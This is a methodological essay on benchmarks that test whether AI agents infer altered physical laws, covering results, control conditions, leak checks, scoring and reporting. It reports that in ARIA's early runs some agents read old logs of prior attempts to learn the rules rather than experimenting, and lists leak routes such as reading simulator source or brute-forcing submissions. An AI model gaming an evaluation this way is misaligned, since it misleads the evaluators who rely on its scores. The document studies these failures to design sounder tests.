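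Small details of the set-up also changed the results. Adding random error at the lowest level tested, 0.0001, reduced GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 12 to 16%. Giving the models a tool for running Python code raised GPT-4.1's average from 5.8% to 18.9% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50.6% to 40.9%. Zheng and colleagues suspect that weaker models used the code for arithmetic they couldn't otherwise do, while stronger ones used it to fit curves and settled too early for a formula that was good enough. An agent that fitted an exponent of 3.08 and stopped would be doing this. The researchers call the evidence for this explanation suggestive because it rests on correlations in the models' reasoning.

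Wiemann and colleagues criticize NewtonBench for changing the parameters of standard laws while keeping each law in its original family. This is partly unfair, since turning an addition into a multiplication does change a law's form. Their claim that benchmarks of this kind largely reveal the structure of the problem is better founded. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), which uses NewtonBench as one of its tests, also notes that the relevant variables for each task are already known. The agent therefore never has to discover that an unlisted quantity affects the result.

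### Rejecting the old law and finding a new one

An agent that fails in an altered world may have kept using the old law, or it may have rejected that law without finding a replacement. *SciGame* helps to separate these explanations by pairing original worlds with altered ones. One collection uses 20 classic scientific relations. In one version of the test, nine models received four preselected readings and had to write down the exact equation. They succeeded in 58.6% of runs on average with the original relations, but every model scored zero with the altered ones.

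Zhao and colleagues think that familiar priors may have kept the models from accepting the altered relations. But the zero could also come from a shortage of data. They acknowledge that four readings weren't enough to settle the altered forms, though four can be plenty to confirm a law the agent already suspects.

Another version of the test supports this reading, at least for the stronger models. The models received a formula that combined the original and altered laws, with an unknown switch between them, and only had to work out which law was in force. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 95% of runs with the classic relations, whether or not Zhao and colleagues had altered them, so it could evidently reject a famous law when given an alternative. DeepSeek-V4 Flash, a weaker model, succeeded in 91.7% of runs with the original laws but only 48.3% with the altered ones. It may in fact have kept defaulting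 to the original laws, although the altered formulas may also have been harder for it.

More data didn't solve the problem of finding the equation. When the models could choose their own experiments, the best one found the exact form of an altered classic relation in only 1.7% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's most common failure across the benchmark was missing the exact equation. Zhao and colleagues report that powerful models tend to fit polynomials, which can match the readings without being the right law.

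*SciGame* and NewtonBench use different laws and scoring rules, which may explain why GPT-6 Astra scores near zero on *SciGame* when GPT-5, a much older model, scored 87.5% on NewtonBench's hard laws. *SciGame* requires the exact expression as well as accurate predictions, while NewtonBench accepts an equation of the right form even if its constants are wrong.

### Worlds with unfamiliar forces

The *DiscoverPhysics* worlds depart further from textbook physics. Wiemann and colleagues published 11 of the 22 worlds and kept the rest private. In a typical world, the agent chooses the starting positions and velocities of some test particles and the times at which to observe them. The simulator returns the particles' paths with random error added. After at most 16 rounds, the agent submits a short explanation of the physics and a program that predicts how particles move.

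To pass a world, the agent must have a prediction error on new particles below 10%, measured relative to how much those particles move, and its explanation must score at least 0.9 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.6 grades the explanation against a marking guide written by people. Wiemann and colleagues tested 11 models and gave each five attempts at every world. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed within five | Explanation score | Prediction error |
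|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% | 0.59 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.5% | 9.1% | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.6% | 9.1% | 0.29 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 9.1% | 0.28 | 2.8 |

A world counts towards the third column if the model passed it at least once, so Claude Opus 4.7's 50% means 11 worlds and GPT-5.5's 36.4% means 8. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which would probably pass more.

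GPT-5.5 predicted better than Claude but explained slightly worse, though the gap between their explanation scores is smaller than the margin of error and could be due to chance. Wiemann and colleagues also think the two models work differently because their scores changed differently with more rounds of experiments. GPT-5.5 gave the better explanations with 2, 4 or 8 rounds, but they stopped improving much after the fourth round, while its predictions kept getting more accurate. Claude kept improving on both, and its explanations overtook GPT-5.5's at 16 rounds. Wiemann and colleagues infer that GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it.

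The pass rate can also understate what a model has inferred. In a public world with an inverse-square force, four of GPT-5.5's five runs identified the force correctly but failed because the numerical method in their programs mishandled a particle that passed straight through the centre.

### Chosen and random experiments

To find out whether the models chose useful experiments, Wiemann and colleagues ran a second condition in which the computer picked the particles' starting points at random. The agent still saw the resulting paths and then proposed laws. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both did better when they chose the starting points themselves, and Claude gained more. The open models did about equally well either way, which suggests that they gained little from choosing.

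In one world, the force between two particles switches between attraction and repulsion, following cos(πt/2), where t is time. Two of Claude's runs in this world show how much can depend on one decision. In the first run, Claude noticed that its test particles' velocities were oscillating, so it asked for observations over much longer times. It had the right law by the fourth round.

In the second run, Claude looked at the early part of the motion, guessed that the force falls in proportion to distance, and tested this guess with even shorter experiments. At t = 0.1, the force is only 1.2% weaker than at the start, so a steady force and an oscillating one look almost the same. At t = 2 the force has reversed completely, but Claude took no measurements that late. All its measurements therefore fit its guess, and after five of its 16 rounds it submitted a law that doesn't depend on time.

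*SciGame* seems to show the opposite. With a budget of eight observations, GPT-6 Astra made sufficiently accurate predictions for altered laws from recent papers in 65.3% of runs when given preset observations and in 30.6% when it chose its own. But the comparison isn't quite fair to the agent, because the preset observations arrived all at once and followed a planned design rather than a random one. Runs in which the agent chose its own experiments also counted as successful only if they finished within eight steps, and many did not. With no fixed limit, choosing its own experiments raised Astra's rate of finding the exact equation for these laws from 9.7% to 16.7%.

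### Sources the agent can't see

One world in *DiscoverPhysics* contains 20 visible particles and 10 invisible ones that also attract the agent's probes. The two leading models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, did not propose in any run that anything was hidden. Claude explained the extra pull by assuming that the visible particles attract more strongly, while GPT-5.5 proposed a force that draws everything towards the centre. In one run, Claude measured an acceleration 6.7 times as large as the visible particles could produce and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion.

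In another world, the particles look alike but belong to three kinds, two that attract with different strengths and one that repels. In all of their ten runs, the two models gave every particle the same strength. In two of those runs, Claude worked out from the data that the particles differed but discarded the result as overfitting.

Pre-training certainly taught both models about dark matter, which astronomers inferred from this sort of unexplained pull, and that electric charges can be positive or negative. The models had the concepts they needed but failed to apply them, so a designer can't assume that an agent will use a concept just because pre-training supplied it.

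The failures may also reflect a sensible reluctance to add invisible particles, since an agent that added one whenever its predictions missed could fit almost any data. That reluctance would have helped Claude if the discrepancy had been noise. But Claude could have checked by releasing more probes in the same place, because noise would vary between runs and the pull of a hidden particle would not.

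### Several unknown rules at once

The benchmarks so far mostly cover physics, and most of their worlds have one central law to find. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes a broader test. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, built five virtual worlds based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world has about five rules, all different from those on Earth, and three to six instruments.

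The agent, called Albert, is a language model that plays several roles in turn. As the Explorer, it makes initial observations. The Theorist then proposes hypotheses and experiments, the Director chooses one to test, and the Technician carries it out. When the records become too long, the Chronicler condenses them. The cycle repeats until the Director submits a theory, which can take up to 24 hours.

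The results varied widely between worlds. GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. An average over the five worlds would hide these differences, and testing only in the chemistry world would have led to a very different view of Gemini.

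ARIA's scoring is generous. ARIA runs each model three times in each world and keeps the best run. A model with an even chance of finding each of five rules would find 2.5 on average in a single run, but its best of three runs would average about 3.4. ARIA also doesn't deduct anything for wrong rules, so an agent that submitted 20 guesses, five of them right, would get full marks. The scores are a reasonable guide to whether newer models do better than older ones scored the same way, but they overstate how reliable any one theory would be.

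In early runs, old logs and shared folders were still visible, and some agents tried to learn the rules by reading about previous attempts instead of doing new experiments. ARIA points out that this was a rational use of the available evidence. However, it meant that the runs were no longer independent and that a high score might not reflect any experiments. ARIA now isolates each run and restricts what the agent can remember from earlier ones.

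ARIA keeps the details of its worlds private so that they don't end up in training data. But this means outsiders can't judge how strange the rules are, which matters because a rule that merely reverses a familiar one would be much easier to guess than one with no counterpart on Earth. Wiemann and colleagues' compromise of publishing half the worlds seems better, because readers can inspect real examples and the private half can still be used to test later models.

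### Whether an altered world is a blank slate

A pre-trained agent enters an altered world with a misleading prior, so it can need more evidence to learn the new laws than an agent with no preference would. It also still knows mathematics and how to run an experiment. The test therefore measures how well the agent revises its beliefs as much as how well it infers a law from nothing.

The prior isn't always misleading, either. In one *DiscoverPhysics* world, gravity weakens in inverse proportion to distance instead of its square. This differs from the familiar three-dimensional law, but it is the standard result for gravity in a flat, two-dimensional universe. Claude Opus 4.7 identified it as such and gave the constant in the formula as 1/(2π), or about 0.159. A fit to part of its noisy data gave 0.191, so Claude probably took the figure from theory. It still needed the experiments to find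 out which theory applied, but it chose among theories it had learned in pre-training.

Some evaluators also warn the agent, as in the *DiscoverPhysics* prompt, that the laws "may differ from those in our own". This is sensible if the designer wants to measure inference, because it tells the agent not to trust its prior. But it gives away the most important step if the designer wants to know whether the agent will notice by itself that a familiar law has failed. Running the test with and without the warning would show how much the agent depends on it.

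Worlds with changed laws test belief revision, which is arguably more useful to measure than forming concepts from nothing. Working scientists start with existing knowledge, and Einstein had to give up parts of a physics that he knew very well. This is a good argument for building such worlds, but an agent's success in one isn't evidence that it could have formed the concepts of force or distance unaided.

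A designer can test inference without the misleading prior by putting an agent with random weights into the same world, since that agent has never learned the original law. If it learns the real and altered versions equally quickly, the altered law isn't inherently harder for that kind of learner. In that case, a pre-trained model that does much worse on the altered version is probably being held back by what it already knows.

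## Checking for leaks and scoring what was inferred

Testing a pre-trained model and an agent with random weights in the same altered world provides one controlled comparison. A designer usually needs several more, because an agent can score well without inferring anything, or badly because the task is unsolvable.

### Five control conditions

The table gives the controls in the order to run them, starting with the cheapest.

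| Control | What changes | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No data | The agent answers without observing or doing anything | It remembered or guessed the answer |
| Blind | The agent acts, but always receives the same observation | The world rewards habits that don't depend on observation |
| Random experiments | The computer picks the experiments | The results would have been just as informative whoever chose them |
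| Law provided | The agent is free to read the law before the task | It failed for some reason other than not knowing the law |
| Human group | People get the same world, instructions and budget | The task is unclear or impossible |

The no-data run needs only a prompt. If the agent names the law in 90% of the worlds without taking a measurement, the designer should replace the worlds before running any other tests. The prompt has to request a best guess, because an agent that gives no answer will score zero even if it could have named the law.

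A blind agent can do well if the layout of the world makes vision unnecessary. *Learning to Navigate Using Mid-Level Visual Priors* gives the example of a straight, narrow corridor that leads to the target, where a robot that can see should have little advantage over one that can't. In one of the paper's tasks, the blind robot lacked only the camera image and still received the direction of its target. A designer has to decide which inputs to freeze and then report the choice.

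The comparison with random experiments is fair only if both agents receive the same number of results. It measures how much an agent gains by choosing its own experiments. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 did better in the *DiscoverPhysics* worlds when it chose its own starting points than when they were random. A stricter version gives a second agent the exact results the first one chose to collect. If the second agent does equally well, the first agent's advantage came from those results.

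### Ignorance or inability

Giving an agent the physical law is most useful after it has failed, because it may have been unable to do the task even with the right knowledge. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 office tasks, such as scoring the risk in contract clauses, to separate a lack of knowledge from an inability to do the task. The design would also suit physics.

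Each task comes with a file of private rules, a few kilobytes long. In a task about the cost of a product's parts, for example, overhead adds 12% at every level of assembly, and a part with no listed price counts as zero. Another company could reasonably use 15%, so even a very capable agent can't work out the right figure from the instruction alone.

The agent gets the same instruction with and without the file. The instruction mentions an "established in-house specification" and tells the agent to use common conventions if it can't find one. An agent without the file therefore gives a definite answer, which a program can mark.

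Tian and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 five times on each task in each condition. It passed 51 of 75 runs (68%) with the file and none of 75 without it. For the costing task, they also gave it a false file of nearly the same length and layout, but with three rules changed. It passed all five runs with the correct file and none of five with the false one. In that task, at least, the agent needed the correct rules, not just a document that looked helpful. A designer of physics tests could also provide a false law, to see whether the agent abandons it when the measurements contradict it.

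Claude failed every run on three of the 15 tasks even with the correct file. Its failures on those tasks without the file are therefore not evidence that it lacked knowledge, since something else was causing it to fail.

A second model, Qwen3.6-Plus, passed only 17 of 75 runs with the file, using a different harness. Tian and colleagues took two tasks on which it had failed all five runs and put the rules and data into an ordinary conversation, with no tools to use or files to find. Qwen stated every rule correctly and got the right answer in all 20 conversations. Since it could apply the rules, the earlier failures probably came from trouble finding files, using tools or formatting the output.

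An agent cannot discover the private rules in these tasks, but in a blank-slate test it should be able to discover the law by experiment. A physics test therefore needs three versions: one that gives the agent the law, one that allows experiments but withholds the law, and one that provides neither. Scores on the first and third versions give a rough ceiling and floor for the score on the second.

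### Looking for leaks

The 75 failures without the file are also a check for leaks, since an agent that found the rules somewhere else should have passed occasionally. The check is weak for any single task, because an agent that fails all five runs could still have a true success rate of up to 43%, by the usual 95% interval. If all 75 runs were equally likely to succeed, the upper limit would be about 5%.

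Tian and colleagues also searched the instructions and data for the private numbers and any mention of the file, using scripts for nine of the 15 tasks. They acknowledge that such a search can't rule out paraphrases or indirect clues. For example, a search for "12%" would miss "twelve parts in a hundred".

A simulated world has more places to search. The main ones are:

- The simulator's source code, if the agent can run programs on the same computer.
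- File names and error messages, which may contain the original names of masked variables.
- Records of earlier runs, which some of ARIA's agents read to learn the rules.
- The internet, where the designer may have published the worlds.
- The marking itself. An agent that can submit as many answers as it likes will eventually find one law among 1,024 by trying them all.

Tian and colleagues recommend putting canary strings (long random identifiers) in test material. If a later model can complete the identifier, its training data probably included the material. If it can't, the material may still have leaked, because someone could have copied the worlds without the identifier.

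### An invented example with 100 worlds

Suppose a designer tests an agent on 100 worlds, once in each of four conditions. These numbers are invented.

| | Solved with data | Solved without data | Gain from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 70 | 45 | 25 |
| Masked names | 30 | 2 | 28 |

Data added about as many worlds to the agent's score when the names were masked (from 2 to 30) as when they were visible (from 45 to 70). Masking lowered the score without data by 43, and that loss of recall more than accounts for the fall from 70 to 30 in the scores with data. Seen alone, the scores with data could suggest that masking made the agent much worse at inference.

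However, this comparison uses raw counts, and the data could help with fewer worlds when the agent could read the names. The agent already had 45 worlds right without the data, so the data could help only with the other 55. It solved 25 of those, or 45%. With masked names, the data could help with 98 worlds, and the agent solved 28 of them, or 29%. If it had solved 45% of the 98, its total would have been about 47. By this estimate, about 23 points of the fall came from lost recall and 17 from weaker inference.

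The two calculations disagree because the totals don't show which worlds the agent solved. The designer can look at the 55 worlds that the agent failed when it had names but no data. If it solves about 25 of them with data and masked names, the names probably contributed little to its inferences there. If it solves only 10, the names probably helped it interpret the measurements, perhaps by suggesting which variables mattered.

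The small difference between the two gains could also be luck. For a success rate p in n worlds, the variance is p(1 − p)/n. If the four scores came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference between the gains would be

√[(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ 100] = 0.083

or about 8 points. The difference of 3 points would then have a 95% range from about −13 to +19, so the experiment couldn't show that the gains were equal, only that it had found no clear difference.

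But the designer used the same 100 worlds each time, so the samples aren't independent. An easy world is likely to be easy in several conditions, and comparing each world with itself removes much of the variation in difficulty. The designer subtracts one gain from the other in each world, then divides the standard deviation of the 100 differences by √100 to get the standard error.

Suppose the data never turned a success into a failure, and 20 worlds gained from data under both sets of names. Another 8 gained only with masked names, 5 gained only with the original names, and the remaining 67 never gained. The standard error is then about 3.6 points. The four totals could be the same with no world gaining under both sets of names, but the standard error would then be about 7.3 points, so a report needs the result for each world. If the agent attempts each world several times, the designer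 should average the attempts within each world before computing the standard error, because five runs in one world aren't equivalent to five different worlds.

### Choosing a readout

These calculations need a way to decide whether the agent has solved a world, and the choice can change the result.

| Readout | What the examiner measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Whether impossible events produce more prediction error | A rule of thumb can produce the right expectation |
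| Behaviour in a changed world | Whether the agent reaches a goal or notices a change | A good model of the world can fail because of poor planning |
| Numerical prediction | The error on new cases | A flexible curve can be accurate without being the law |
| Submitted equation | Whether the formula has the right form | The agent may have learned a useful relation it can't write down |
| Written explanation | Whether the text identifies the right causes | The text may describe knowledge the agent never used |

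The agent that fitted a power law to the screened force would pass a lenient prediction test between the two distances it measured, but it would fail a test of the equation or a prediction test at twice the larger distance. Accurate prediction over a wider range doesn't establish that a model has inferred the law either, as the transformer trained on planetary orbits showed.

An agent without language can't explain what it has learned, but an examiner can still test it by measuring its surprise, behaviour and numerical predictions. An examiner who instead attaches a trained decoder to the agent may end up measuring what the decoder learned.

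A pre-trained agent with language can write a sensible paragraph about conservation of energy even if it didn't use that principle to reach its answer. A researcher interviewed by Quanta Magazine (2026) said that a model's reasoning text doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model, and that much of the text can be removed without making it less useful.

Grading by a person or another model doesn't solve this, since the grader sees only the text. A person may be impressed by fluent physics, and a model may prefer the textbook law to a correct but unfamiliar one. A marking guide helps with both problems. The designer can also give the explanation to an agent that hasn't seen the data and ask it to predict new cases. If it can't, the explanation probably left out something important. *DiscoverPhysics* requires both an accurate prediction and a good explanation, which is safer than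 relying on either alone.

### AutumnBench

AutumnBench uses only behaviour, so people and machines can take the same test whether or not they can describe what they learned. Warrier and colleagues based it on a general protocol they call WorldTest. After the agent has explored a world without a reward, resetting it as often as it likes, the examiner creates a challenge from that world:

(original world, hidden settings) → (changed world, scoring rule, number of steps)

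The agent knows the type of challenge before it explores, but not the hidden settings, such as when a rule will change. It can therefore prepare without knowing which facts to memorise.

AutumnBench has 43 grid worlds, 17 of which include some randomness. Each world has one challenge of each type, for a total of 129.

| Challenge | What the agent does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Masked frame | Watches a partly covered sequence and picks the missing part of the last frame from six options | 1 if right, otherwise 0 |
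| Change detection | Acts in a world where one rule changes, then names the first frame that breaks the old rules | 1 if exact or one step early, less if late, 0 if earlier |
| Planning | Produces a target arrangement in part of the grid, without resets | 1 if it succeeds, otherwise 0 |

The penalty for late detection depends on the ratio between the step the agent names and the step when the rule changes. If the rule changes at step 10, an agent that names step 20 scores about 0.71, and one that names step 30 scores about 0.44. The score never falls below about 0.2, however late the answer, so an agent that always named the last frame of a long session could earn some credit without learning the rules.

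The five models were Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B, all released in 2025. People scored close to the maximum and beat the models in every world and on every type of challenge.

An agent that acts at random gives a baseline score. It has a one-in-six chance of answering a masked-frame question correctly, and with 1,000 steps it reached the planning goals in about 40% of attempts. It reached nine of the 43 goals every time and never reached 13 others. Success on one of the nine is therefore weak evidence of learning unless the tested agent gets there much faster than the random one. At the other extreme, Warrier and colleagues built an agent with access to each world's actual program, which is a version of the law-provided control.

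The human scores are hard to compare directly with the model scores. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the "human" score is the 80th percentile of their results, which Warrier and colleagues chose because some participants made little effort. A masked-frame or planning problem therefore gets a human score of 1 if at least five of the 20 people solve it. If everyone had a 40% chance of solving each such problem, at least five people would succeed about 95% of the time, so the average human score would be about 95%. Each model had one run per problem, so a model with the same 40% chance would score about 40%.

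The conditions also differed. People saw a moving picture that advanced three to eight times a second, while the models received grids of colour names and could take as long as they liked. People probably did better than these models, since the gap remained large with several versions of the prompt, but the true gap may be smaller than the measured one. A fairer comparison would set the models against the average person who passed the attention checks, and would run each model several times.

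Differences in exploration help explain the gap. Resetting and waiting each made up about 12.5% of people's distinct actions, but for every model the two together made up less than 7%. Claude never reset the world in 31 of the 43 environments. After a reset, people often repeated much of what they had just done, which makes it possible to change one thing and compare the results. The models repeated their actions much less. Warrier and colleagues point out that this is only a correlation, and a designer could test whether resetting helps by taking the reset button away from some people.

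AutumnBench doesn't keep prior knowledge out. Fourteen of its worlds resemble known board games or puzzles, including Nim, and 15 imitate familiar physical processes such as floating or plant growth. Testing an agent on the challenge without letting it explore first would show how much of its score depends on recognising these games and processes.

### Reading the agent's working

The final score may also not show how an agent treated its evidence. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran three models more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label the steps in 626 written records as hypotheses, tests, evidence and so on, and to link steps that depended on each other. They counted a result as ignored evidence if it had no link to any later step.

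| Pattern | Share of records |
|---|---|
| The agent ignored evidence | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
| It revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 26% |
| It used several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

In one run, Claude had to identify a molecule from its spectra. It simulated a candidate and noticed that one signal came from six hydrogen atoms, while the real measurement showed three. It wrote that the candidate must be wrong, but submitted it anyway on the grounds that simulations are only approximate.

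Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains that the 68% is the share of runs in which an agent ignored evidence at least once, so it may be less bad than it sounds. An agent that collected 20 results and had a 95% chance of using each one would still ignore at least one in 64% of runs. This may partly explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and tended to make more tool calls than the others, ignored evidence in 81% of its records, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B.

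The labelling may also have raised the figure. The labelling model worked through short stretches of each record and was told to leave out any link it was unsure of, and every missing link could make a result look ignored. Human reviewers agreed with 95.7% of its labels in a sample of 25 records, but checking existing labels is a poor way to find missing ones. A result could also look ignored because the agent used it without mentioning it.

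These rates combine successful and failed runs. The rate of ignored evidence was highest, at 82%, in tasks that mainly required following a procedure. The best agents scored nearly full marks on some of these tasks, so ignoring evidence probably didn't always prevent a correct answer.

The position paper *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* gives more direct evidence. A coding agent tried to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in a physics simulation. In 4 of 20 runs with the main model, and 4 of 8 runs with two other models, the agent's result looked right, but the reasoning behind it failed when the conditions changed.

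Ríos-García and colleagues' conclusion that scoring outcomes can't detect faulty reasoning holds only for one outcome under one set of conditions. Those eight runs would have failed a second test under new conditions, and the examiner wouldn't have needed to read any reasoning. Written records are still useful for deciding which conditions to change. If the records show that an agent never tested whether a force depends on time, for example, the examiner can ask it to predict what happens much later.

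### What to report

A report of a blank-slate test should include at least:

- **Permitted priors:** the facts, concepts and methods the agent could have had from its training, design, prompt and harness.
- **Experience budget:** the number of observations, actions and submitted answers, and who chose the experiments.
- **Number of runs:** how many worlds and how many runs in each, the result for every world, and whether the headline score is an average or a best attempt.
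- **Controls:** the score in each condition, including how the designer combined the human results.
- **Leak checks:** which files, messages and records the designer searched, what the agent could open, and any leaks that turned up.
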